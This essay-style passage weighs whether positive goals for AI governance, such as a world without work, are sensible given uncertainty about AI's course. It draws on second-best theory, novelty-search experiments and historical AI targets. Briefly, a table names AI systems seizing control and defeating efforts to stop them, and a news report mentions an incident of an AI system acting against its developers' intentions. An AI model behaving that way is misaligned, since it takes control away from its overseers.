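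Suppose a factory is the only seller of some product and also pollutes a river. In an ideal economy, the factory would have competitors and would pay for its pollution. A lone seller keeps its price high by producing less than competing firms would, which also limits the pollution. If the government brings in competitors but can't make anyone pay for pollution, output rises and the river gets dirtier. People may then be worse off even though the economy has moved closer to the ideal.

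Page describes a similar case at a university where officials assign professors to courses and students bid for places using a special currency. The officials can see from the bids which professors the students want. Suppose that in the ideal university the professors would vote on who teaches what. If the university adopts only that part of the ideal, the professors may trade votes, and the officials who could have used the bids no longer make the decision.

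The goal of a world without work can run into the same problem. Its two conditions are that machines do all the work and that everyone has a secure income without a job. Here are some invented scores.

| | No secure income without a job | Secure income without a job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People still do much of the work | 5 | 4 |
| Machines do all the work | 3 | 10 |

The top left is roughly today. If machines take over and nobody arranges another source of income, most people lose their wages, so the score drops to 3. If the government pays everyone a good income while society still needs plumbers and nurses, taxes rise and too few people do those jobs, so it drops to 4. Let *a* be 1 if machines do all the work and 0 if they don't, and let *b* be 1 or 0 in the same way for the income. The score is then

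*V* = 5 − 2*a* − *b* + 8*ab*

Each condition alone lowers the score, and only the last term, which requires both, raises it. If machines will never be able to do all the work, *a* stays at 0 and the best possible score is 5. A government that introduces the income anyway, because it is part of the ideal, makes things worse.

The right policy depends on what AI will be able to do, which looks like strong support for premise 3, but the government doesn't need a very precise forecast. Let *q* be the chance that machines will do all the work, and suppose the government can't affect it. The expected score with the income is 4(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 4 + 6*q*. Without the income it is 5(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 5 − 2*q*. The income is the better choice when 8*q* > 1, that is, when *q* is above 12.5%.

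So a minister who puts the chance at 20% and a minister who puts it at 80% should make the same decision, despite their huge disagreement about the AI pathway. Premise 3 requires a reasonably good prediction, but here it is enough to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. That threshold depends on the scores. If a premature basic income would reduce the score to 1 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 4/11, or about 36%, and many informed people's estimates would fall on either side of it. Timing also matters, because a government that pays the income for thirty years before the machines arrive has to make up for the harm done in those years.

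The theorem is also a problem for piecemeal reform. A careful follower of Popper who starts with a score of 5 might try one change at a time. She automates the work, sees the score fall to 3 and reverses the change. She introduces the income, sees the score fall to 4 and reverses that too. She has learned something true from each experiment, but she stays at 5 and never finds out that the two changes together would have scored 10. To find out, she needs some idea beforehand that the changes belong together. People get such ideas by thinking about what a good society would look like as a whole.

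Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that partial progress towards an ideal *can* be harmful. If the two single changes had scored 6 and 7, a reformer could have made them in either order and been better off at every step. Which case applies to a given goal depends on how its parts interact, and somebody has to study that. For example, someone who proposes to automate all work should say what happens if the machines arrive but people don't get the income.

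### Can people just compare the options?

Perhaps people can manage without such treacherous ideals, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain in the world to compare the heights of two other mountains. Similarly, the people who campaigned against slavery didn't have to agree on what a perfectly just society would be. They only had to see that a society without slavery was better than one with it.

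Sen also thinks that knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough to rank the alternatives. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may hate a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Page gives a numerical version with ten policy areas. One society differs from the ideal in two areas and scores 80, while another differs in eight and scores 90. Ranking them by resemblance to the ideal would put the worse one first.

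Sen's argument seriously challenges the claim that people must settle on an end state before they can do anything useful. But it is compatible with other positive objectives. Comparing two societies requires a view of what makes a society better, such as more security or more freedom to choose one's work. That view is enough to set a directional goal, such as putting more emphasis on economic equality.

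The philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He grants that people can compare two small peaks without knowing which peak is the highest. But if they want to reach the highest one, it matters whether each small peak is on the way there. A local gain may block a larger gain later, and people who compare only the options in front of them won't foresee this.

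Suppose society scores 50 and a government is choosing between two reforms. Topping up low wages raises the score to 60, and making a small payment to every citizen raises it to 55. Someone who compares these results will choose the wage top-up. But the top-up ties people's income more closely to having a job, and employers who benefit from it will fight to keep it. The small payment could grow into a full basic income, which would score 80 once machines do most of the work. If the chance of that is *p*, and the top-up would block it, then the payment's eventual score averages 55 + 25*p*, which is higher than 60 if *p* is greater than 20%.

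Simmons is right that the first comparison leaves something out. However, the government in this example only needs to look one reform further ahead and ask which options each choice would close off. It doesn't need to know what a perfect society is. Sen could accept this by comparing sequences of reforms instead of single ones. The further ahead people look, the more they run into Gaus's problem, because they know less about the societies they have to score. Some computer experiments with "novelty search" (a method that ignores its target) suggest that a long-run goal can even hide the best route.

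Sen and Simmons seem to mean different things by doing without a goal, but a waystation gives each of them most of what they want. It is close enough to compare with the alternatives, and people choose it partly for the options it keeps open. If nobody can say whether society will want to keep jobs, the small payment has the advantage of being compatible with either answer. Keeping options open still takes some knowledge of AI's course, since a government can't do it without any idea of what might close them.

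### Do goals of avoiding harm do any better?

A sceptic could accept all these replies and still say that people who work on AI governance should stick to preventing harm. Popper, who wanted governments to remove concrete evils and leave happiness to private effort, would probably have agreed. But if uncertainty about AI's course damages negative goals as much as positive ones, it is also a reason to stop working on the risks of AI. Few people who doubt the value of ideal governance want that.

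Negative goals need predictions. To prevent a harm, people need a *threat model*, an account of who or what would cause the harm and by what steps. The table lists some of the assumptions that two negative goals and two positive ones depend on. The positive goals and their assumptions come from *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*.

| Goal | Some claims behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Stop AI systems from seizing control | Developers will build systems that pursue aims nobody intended; those systems could defeat attempts to stop them |
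| Stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons | AI gives them help they couldn't easily get elsewhere; defenders can't use AI to cancel out the advantage |
| Let communities live by their own ideals, with a right to leave | People can still leave when some parties are vastly more powerful than others; communities can agree on the basic rules |
| Keep society's options open until people know more | Learning more is worth the delay; the institutions that keep options open won't become permanent themselves |

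The claims in the top half are at least as technical as those in the bottom half, and people argue about them at least as fiercely. Someone in the "mirage" camp would reject the whole first row.

Threat models can also favor opposite policies. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, people who mainly fear catastrophic misuse of AI tend to accept more concentrated power, because a few responsible developers are easier to control. People who mainly fear lock-in, or a small group seizing power, want power spread widely even if that brings some chaos. The goal of avoiding catastrophe doesn't settle whether a government should let companies release their most powerful models for anyone to download. The answer depends partly on whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, a fact about the pathway that nobody knows.

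But negative goals do seem to have a clear advantage in that people agree on them more readily. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that nearly every system of values counts extinction, mass suffering and permanent disempowerment as bad, while people disagree widely about what flourishing is. A commenter on another forum post, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, likewise claims that human values converge more on what to avoid than on what to seek. Neither offers survey data, but the claim is very plausible. The World Economic Forum's participants disagreed about basic income, but it's hard to imagine them disagreeing about whether human extinction would be bad.

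Popper explained this kind of agreement by saying that evils are "with us here and now". The poor and the unemployed can describe what they are going through, and others can listen to them. His explanation works for harms AI already causes, such as intrusive surveillance at work, but not for an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. People agree that a takeover would be terrible, but they disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it. Agreement on disasters therefore makes it easier to choose a goal, but not much easier to find the path, which was the subject of Premise 3.

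Popper also had a moral reason for putting evils first. He thought that a suffering person has a claim on our help and that a person who is already doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. Someone who holds this view can reasonably give priority to negative goals. But this reason would be just as good if everyone knew exactly how AI would develop, so it can't support an objection based on uncertainty.

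People insure their houses without expecting a fire, so perhaps it makes sense to guard against disasters without a good forecast. If so, a small chance of a large gain should also be enough to justify action. Suppose a policy costs 1 and lowers the chance of losing 1,000 by half a percentage point. It prevents a loss of 5 on average, so it is worth buying. A policy that costs 1 and raises the chance of gaining 1,000 by half a percentage point is worth buying for the same reason, since it brings a gain of 5 on average.

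Permanence matters more. If a country fails to introduce a good basic income this decade, it can usually try again in the next, but nobody can try again after extinction. This is a good reason to put preventing extinction ahead of most positive goals. But people can also miss a good future permanently, so it doesn't put every negative goal ahead of every positive one. Suppose a few companies come to own all the machines and write the laws so that nobody can ever tax them. Everyone survives, but later generations can't undo the result. Whether a government aimed to "prevent permanent inequality" or to "share the gains from automation widely", it would need to act before this happened, and it would pass nearly the same laws. It would be odd for uncertainty to rule out only the second goal when the main difference is phrasing.

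A negative goal is often easier to achieve because it covers so many outcomes. A society that can't see where it is going is more likely to end up in one of the many futures without a catastrophe than in one particular utopia. But the goal doesn't help anyone choose among those futures. Both of the Forum's visions of work avoid catastrophe, for example, so aiming to avoid it doesn't help a minister decide whether to tax automation. Positive goals can also be broad. "Everyone should be better off than people are today" allows a wide range of futures, while "no company should ever use AI to manipulate a voter" is negative and very hard to achieve. A goal's breadth seems to matter more than whether it is positive or negative.

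Some negative goals do seem unusually well founded. Mathematicians know which of today's common codes a large quantum computer could break, and engineers can start replacing those codes without knowing when anyone will build the computer. Few goals for advanced AI, positive or negative, involve a mechanism that people understand so well.

Anyone who rejects positive goals because AI's course is uncertain, but still wants to prevent AI catastrophes, has to point to some further difference between the two and show that it applies to the goals in question. The comparison with prevention doesn't show that any positive goal is worth pursuing, since two goals can share the same weakness and both be bad. It also doesn't settle how people should divide their time, because a well-understood threat may deserve far more work than a vague hope. And a determined sceptic could accept the comparison and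 give up both kinds of long-range goal. She would work only on harms that AI is already causing, and would have to ignore the risk of an AI takeover as well as the hope of a world without work.

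## What happens when a target is set before the route is known?

Gaus's rugged landscape is a thought experiment, but computer scientists have built small artificial worlds where the way to the goal leads downhill, and counted how often a program reaches it. Governments and companies have also set targets for AI before anyone knew how to reach them. This evidence helps test whether aiming at a distant goal brings people closer to it, though none of it is about redesigning a whole society.

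### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, simulated a robot that has to drive through a maze. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns these readings into steering. Nobody programs the network by hand. The computer breeds it:

1. Start with a population of 250 simple networks.
2. Let each network drive the robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot stops.
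3. Give each network a score.
4. Copy the highest-scoring networks with small random changes.
5. Repeat until a robot stops within five units of the goal, or until the computer has tried 250,000 networks.

Lehman and Stanley ran this procedure with two different scores. The usual score is nearness to the goal:

*f* = *b* − *d*

Here *d* is the distance from the robot's stopping place to the goal, and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. The alternative score is novelty:

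*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)]

Here *x* is the robot's stopping place, and *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* nearest places where other robots have stopped, including some from earlier generations. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance. A robot gets a high score for stopping where few robots have stopped before, and the goal doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose robot A drives into a dead end 20 units from the goal, while robot B enters the winding corridor that leads to the goal but stops 60 units away from it. If *b* is 300, A scores 280 and B scores 240, so A has more descendants and the computer keeps exploring the dead end. If the computer scores them for novelty instead, with *k* = 3, B does better. Many robots have already stopped in the dead end, so A's nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away and its score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5. B's are 20,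 25 and 30 units away, so it scores about 642. B now has more descendants, and one of them may get round the next bend.

Lehman and Stanley tried both scores on a medium maze and on a hard one with more misleading dead ends. They also tried them on the hard maze with two outer walls removed, so that the robot could drive off into empty space. As a check, they assigned scores at random in the two closed mazes. The table shows how many runs found the goal.

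| Maze | Score for nearness | Score for novelty | Random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tried |

In the medium maze, searching for novelty and aiming for nearness to the goal both always worked, but novelty needed about 18,000 tries on average and nearness about 56,000. In the hard maze, aiming for nearness was no better than scoring at random (a later passage of the paper gives 4 of 40 for nearness). In the open maze, novelty search also failed almost every time, probably because a robot can be "new" there by wandering off in a slightly different direction, which teaches it nothing about the maze.

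Novelty search still uses the goal, so the hard maze results don't show that goals do harm. The computer has to check whether each robot has arrived, and Lehman and Stanley knew what they were looking for when they decided to compare robots by where they stop. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

The experiment removed one measure of progress, the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a terrible measure in this maze. If the computer had measured distance along the corridors instead, B would have outscored A, and aiming at the goal would probably have worked very well. But measuring along the corridors requires a map, and according to the objection, we have no map of the AI pathway. So I think the experiment supports a version of premise 3: without a map, a step that looks like progress can be worse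 than a step chosen at random.

Lehman and Stanley found the same result outside mazes, when they bred networks to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, the robots bred for distance walked 2.9 metres on average, and the robots bred for novelty walked 4.0 metres. A score for distance can favour robots that lunge forward and fall over, because lunging covers a metre quickly, even though it is a poor start on learning to walk.

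### Can greatness be planned?

Stanley and Lehman generalized these results in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), a book for non-specialists. They accept that objectives work for modest aims, where people already know roughly which steps to take. For very ambitious aims, they argue, the necessary steps rarely resemble the goal, so someone who keeps choosing whatever looks most like the goal will reject those steps. For example, the people who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers, and a Victorian who wanted a computer would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes. Stanley and Lehman advise following what is new and interesting, and collecting stepping stones without asking where they lead. In an earlier, more technical chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less people learn from whether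 they seem to be getting closer.

If this is true of social goals, it is a stronger argument against positive goals than the objection that AI's course is too uncertain. "Nobody should have to work" would be useless as a guide, and pursuing it would also lead people away from whatever might bring it about.

Some of their best evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Visitors ended up with recognisable things, such as a car, that they hadn't set out to make. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley made pictures found this way the targets of an automatic search with the same algorithm. The search generally failed to find them again. The visitors did have taste, though, and could tell that one picture was more promising than another.

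Other researchers have tried to combine novelty with quality. The MAP-Elites method divides possible behaviours into cells, such as the squares of a grid laid over the maze, and keeps the best performer in each cell. A mediocre robot in an unexplored corner survives because it competes only with other robots in that corner. Lehman and Stanley themselves suggested using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an ordinary objective to improve it. They also cite a replication of the maze experiment in which searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

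*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) goes further and drops the explicit reward for variety. It uses a version of the same maze and divides the objective by area. With four areas, a robot gets a separate score for the reward it collects in each quarter of the maze, and the four scores add up to the original objective. The computer picks each parent by "lexicase selection", putting the scores in a random order and keeping only the robots that do best on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A robot that does well in a quarter that few others visit can be picked when that quarter comes first. With 16 or 64 areas, this method outperformed MAP-Elites.

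This is a good reply to the strongest reading of Stanley and Lehman. The experimenters kept the objective and still got good results in a deceptive maze, so the trouble seems to come from measuring all progress with a single number. A government that wants to get rid of bad jobs could make the same mistake with a single index of job quality. A city that had nearly ended night shifts but still had low wages might look like a failure on the index, and nobody would copy what it had done about night shifts.

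### From mazes to societies

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the maze a metaphor for search, with walls standing for whatever separates one design from a better one. In principle, the designs could be institutions, but some features of the experiment are hard to reproduce in a society.

When a robot fails in the maze, almost nothing is lost. Novelty search needed about 35,000 tries on average to solve the hard maze. If 200 countries each tried a new set of institutions every five years, they would make 40 tries a year and take 875 years to reach 35,000. Even then, each country would have to learn from the others as reliably as the computer copies a network. Companies and cities can try things faster than countries, but they can't test a national tax system.

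An experiment's novelty also doesn't show whether it will hurt people. Letting an AI system run a country's courts with no right of appeal would be very new, and it could do serious harm. Lehman and Stanley suggest a partial remedy based on natural evolution, where organisms can live in many different ways but must survive long enough to reproduce. A search could likewise reward novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard. For AI, the standard might be that people can reverse an experiment if it goes badly. Someone would still have to judge in advance which experiments are reversible, which takes some knowledge of the pathway.

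The open maze, which has no outer walls, may be the closest match to AI. A walled maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a program that keeps looking for new ones eventually finds the goal. There is no obvious limit on the number of new AI products or ways to organise work, and we would probably learn nothing from most of them about living well without jobs. To explore them efficiently, people need some idea of which ones are worth pursuing. A directional goal such as "try things that might give people more control over their time" would be enough to narrow the search.

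People have an advantage over the robots because they can look ahead and talk about what they see. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* tested a method in which a person picks promising behaviours and the computer generates variations on them. This method found solutions faster than novelty search alone. The person didn't need to know the route, but did need to recognise a good intermediate step, which is easier in a maze on a screen than in politics.

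The experiments give people a reason to avoid choosing policies for their resemblance to a distant ideal, but not much reason to give up the ideal. For example, someone who wants a world where nobody does work they hate can let unions, cities and firms try very different approaches, and use that goal to judge which have worked.

### Choosing the technology in advance

Nobody can run a national research programme repeatedly to measure its success rate, but organisations have set several well-known targets for AI while the route was still unclear. These targets differed in how much of the route they specified.

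| Target | What the organisers fixed | What had to be true | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Parallel computers for reasoning with knowledge, based on logic programming | Logic programming suits both the hardware and the software that people will want | Fast prototypes, little commercial use |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, with three military applications to prove it | Chips, computer designs and AI software improve in step | Useful technology, but no machine intelligence |
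| DARPA Grand Challenges, 2004 and 2005 | A desert course for vehicles to complete without a driver | Some combination of available sensors and software is good enough | No finishers in 2004, five in 2005 |
| OpenAI's targets, set in 2025 | An AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AI agents keep improving at longer tasks, and research divides into tasks they can do | By OpenAI's own measurements, it met the 2026 target |

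Japan's project fixed the most in advance. The country's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that would reason with knowledge, for instance about legal cases, instead of just processing data. According to the *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* by ICOT, the institute that ran the work, the project assumed that logical inference would be the core of such computing and therefore adopted logic programming. In this approach, people write down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carl's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls the choice of logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis".

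In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström describe the plan as having three parts: software for handling knowledge, machines with many processors working in parallel, and a logic language to join the two. Even if each part worked, the project could fail if customers turned out to want some other kind of software, or if the language suited only the software or only the machines.

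In 1982 the organisers left some of the planning for later. ICOT divided the ten years into three stages, planned the details of each at the end of the one before, and expected budgets to depend on results. The researchers also changed their minds about the language. They had started with Prolog, which can try one rule and then go back and try another if it fails. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how they moved to "committed choice" when they combined logic programming with parallel machines. In committed choice, the computer takes the first rule whose condition holds and sticks with it. This was a substantial revision, but they were still doing logic programming.

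Whether the project succeeded depends on which target one uses. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tarnlund judged it by its research plan, not its vision. The prototype machines performed about 100 million logical inferences a second, which he concluded exceeded the original target, though he admitted that the units might not be quite the same. Shapiro (1992), who had helped to invent logic programming languages, agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and others had hoped that the project would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt and that commercial uses would be well under way by then, and neither had happened. He thought one reason was that the researchers had developed the applications in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

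The *New York Times* was harsher, reporting in June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. According to the story, which is reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the chosen path looked wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's direction by 1992. Japan's ability to stay the course, usually a strength, had become a liability. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million. The benefits to Japan included hundreds of engineers with advanced training.

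John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, foresaw much of this. In his review of a book about the project, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful about moving computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because parts of that goal, such as common sense, needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

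McCarthy's forecast was right on both counts, which is a problem for premise 4. He couldn't predict the course of computing in the 1980s, but he could tell which parts of the target depended on engineering and which depended on unknown science. Still, it is easy to pick out the person who turned out to be right forty years later, and the book he was reviewing predicted substantial success.

Strategic Computing was partly an American response to Japan. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the program and, according to War on the Rocks, spent over $1 billion on it. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised the country a broad line of machine intelligence technology. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the applications meant to win military support: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy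 and robotic vehicles for the Army.

DARPA hoped that these applications would pull the underlying research along. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that many of the benchmarks came from what the applications needed. For example, computers were supposed to understand speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place. Researchers had more freedom than under the Japanese plan, since DARPA backed several computer designs at once. But a pilot's assistant needs fast chips, good software and reliable speech recognition together, so a delay in any of them holds up the rest.

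*Strategic computing*, Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, concludes that it produced significant technological successes but never achieved machine intelligence. They think the goal was a powerful way to organise related research. It didn't solve the problem of coordinating that research, and they find it hard to see how it could have. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book on Gwern.net, suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. If so, better management might have saved money, but it couldn't have achieved machine intelligence.

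Stanley and Lehman could add that DARPA was looking in the wrong place. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while the agency was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had supported networking instead. But this comparison picks out a success in hindsight and omits all the other cheap projects that came to nothing. The Web also ran on the internet, which grew out of a network that DARPA had deliberately funded.

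### Choosing only the finish line

In 2004 DARPA set a different kind of target. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could most quickly complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, within a time limit and with no driver or remote control. Teams could choose their own vehicles, sensors and software. Fifteen vehicles set out, and the best one traveled a little over seven miles.

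DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005, over 132 miles. To set this goal, it didn't need to know which technical approach was better. Five vehicles finished. Stanford's, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours. It used lasers to find drivable ground nearby, and learned from the results to recognize drivable ground farther away with a camera. Carnegie Mellon's team, which relied more on preparing a detailed route in advance, came second and third.

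The target still assumed that somebody could soon build such a vehicle, and it relied on satellite navigation, since DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates. But if lasers had proved useless in dust, another team could have won with cameras, whereas a fatal flaw in logic programming would have hurt every part of Japan's plan. DARPA also found out quickly and cheaply when things went wrong. After the first race, everybody knew how far each vehicle had got, and DARPA still had the prize money, though the teams had spent plenty of their own.

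OpenAI's targets, announced in October 2025, also describe a result and leave the method open, but it is much harder to tell whether they have been met. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern target.

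OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents' success rates had generally risen since January, but in the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

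These figures are compatible with OpenAI's claim, since an intern who needs help hasn't failed. But a wide range of other figures would be compatible too, because the definition doesn't say what share of the tasks the system must complete or how much help it can have. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, on data that outsiders can't check. Anyone in the desert in 2005 could see that the Stanford car had finished, whereas OpenAI set the target for the research intern, defined it, ran the measurements and announced the result.

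Meeting the 2026 target is also limited evidence that the 2028 target will be met. Building the intern required AI to keep improving for eleven months at tasks that people had already defined, and a steady trend made that a reasonable bet. An automated researcher would presumably have to do more of the work that OpenAI says people still do, such as setting priorities and judging which ideas to pursue. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce.

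### Did leaving the method open make the difference?

The two programmes of the 1980s fell short of their larger aims, and the two later efforts met a target, at least by OpenAI's account. These cases are weak evidence that people should fix the outcome and leave the method open, though that may well be good advice.

There are six ways to pick which two of four cases succeed. If success had nothing to do with the method, the two open cases would be the successful ones one time in six. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the labels are debatable. Strategic Computing left many methods open. The Fifth Generation project counts as a success if Tarnlund is right to judge it by its research plan. Anyone who made the same comparison in the summer of 2004 would have counted the Grand Challenge as a failure, with the same rules.

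The cases also differ in ways that matter at least as much as the method. Driving across a desert is a far narrower task than general machine intelligence, and the teams of 2005 had computers that nobody could buy in 1985. OpenAI was predicting less than a year ahead, and the Japanese planners ten years ahead. These are famous projects, so they are not a fair sample. Many prizes and company targets that left the method open must have failed without anyone writing a history of them.

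Fixing the method sometimes works, too. McCarthy compared the AI programmes of his day with the Apollo project, which had a fairly precise plan from start to finish and ruthlessly cut whatever didn't belong to it. He thought this was possible because getting to the Moon didn't depend on new scientific discoveries. He expected the same approach to be disastrous for AI because nobody could predict which research would be relevant. In his view, planners can fix as much of the method as existing science supports. This view fits all four cases better than a general rule against fixing the method, though McCarthy formed it before any of them had ended.

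Four cases are enough to disprove a claim that something can never happen. The 2005 race shows that a target can be useful before anyone knows how to reach it, and the Fifth Generation machines show that a project can meet its technical target and still disappoint the people who had hopes for it.

Reaching a target doesn't show that it was worth reaching. The US Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the Grand Challenges were meant to help meet it. The army missed that goal by a long way, despite the success in the desert. Engineers from the races went on to build driverless taxis, which may turn out to matter more. But nobody can judge from the winning time or the number of finishers whether unmanned combat vehicles or driverless taxis make the world better.

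The same is true of an automated AI researcher. OpenAI hopes that it would make advanced AI cheaper and help with safety research. But OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says that a rapid version of it isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the announcement came a day after the company acknowledged another incident of "misalignment", in which an AI system acted against its developers' intentions. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, it will have shown that it can build what it said it would, but people who want a world without hateful jobs would still have to ask whether an automated researcher brings that world closer, and who would decide what it works on.

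## Can a goal rest on few technical claims?

Japan's Fifth Generation project could succeed only if logic programming suited the machines, the software and the customers. DARPA's desert race could succeed with any combination of sensors and software that worked. The argument is that social goals also differ in how many technical claims they rest on. If a goal makes sense on most AI pathways, people can adopt it before they know which one they are on.

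### The arithmetic of joint claims

Suppose a goal makes sense only if ten technical claims are all true. Each has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, which means that the truth of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the goal needs only three such claims, the chance is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Someone who switches from the ten-claim goal to the three-claim goal raises her chance almost fivefold without learning anything new about AI.

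Real claims about AI are rarely independent, though. If AI learns to do a lawyer's job, it can probably do an accountant's too. The correct calculation uses *conditional probabilities*, so that each claim gets the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true:

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI keeps improving at its present pace. If it does, each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and if it stalls, each has a 35% chance. Each claim alone still has an 80% chance, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But if the first claim is true, the second has an 88% chance, and if the first nine are true, the tenth has a 95% chance. The chance that all ten are true is now about 45%.

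One claim can also make another less likely, even if both are plausible on their own. For example, if AI will soon do most office jobs, governments are less likely to have time to prepare. The table shows how claims that each have an 80% chance can combine.

| How the claims are related | All three true | All ten true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They always fail together | 80% | 80% |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 65% | 45% |
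| They are independent | 51% | 11% |
| They fail at different times as far as possible | 40% | 0% |

The bottom row comes from adding the failure rates. Each claim fails 20% of the time, so if no two ever fail together, at least one of three claims fails 60% of the time, and at least one of five always fails.

The range in each column is a better reason to prefer short lists than the independent case. With three claims, the chance that all of them are true is between 40% and 80%, however they are related. With ten, it could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Narrowing that range would take a good model of how the parts of AI's course affect each other, which, according to the objection, nobody has.

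### How finely should people split a plan?

Someone can make a goal look hopeless by splitting the plan for it into many stages. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and each has a 97% chance of working if the previous ones did. The whole plan then has a 74% chance of working. But many people are reluctant to give a figure as high as 97% for anything to do with AI. If they say 90% for each stage, their estimate for the whole plan drops to 35%. If they split the same plan into twenty stages and still say 90% for each, their estimate drops to 12%, although they have learned nothing more about the plan.

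People also tend to give later stages the probability they have today, without assuming that the earlier stages worked. Stage eight matters only once stages one to seven have worked, and if they have, stage eight is usually more likely to work too. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out the chance that a plan can skip or replace a stage.

Judging a plan only as a whole has the opposite fault. Someone who asks only whether machines will do all work by 2050 may say 50% and forget that those machines need factories, electricity and permission to enter people's homes. It makes sense to estimate the whole and the parts separately, and to find out why the answers differ.

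The number of claims behind a goal depends partly on how we write them down. "Machines can do all work" is one claim, or several hundred if each occupation gets its own. Comparing the pathways on which each goal makes sense is more reliable. One goal assumes less than another if it makes sense on every pathway where the other does, and on some more. It is then at least as likely to make sense, however we count the claims and however they are connected.

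By this test, automating only the work people dislike doesn't clearly assume less than automating all work. It requires less engineering, since machines that can do everything can also do the unpleasant jobs. But it also requires employers to keep paying people for the pleasant jobs, and they may stop if machines can do those jobs for a tenth of the price. So it makes sense on some pathways where automating all work fails, but may fail on some where automating all work makes sense. "Share whatever gains AI brings" does assume less than "share the gains from complete automation", because it fits every pathway the narrower goal fits, as well as those where AI stops improving halfway.

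### Finding the claims behind a plan

The American research organisation RAND developed a method for finding such claims around the end of the Cold War. As Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain, national security planners used to extrapolate trends to the most likely future and plan for that. This was reasonable while the world was stable, but once the Soviet empire had collapsed no single future was very likely. Their alternative starts from something planners can know, which is what their own plan takes for granted:

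1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is a statement about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false.
3. Choose *signposts*, meaning events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less secure.
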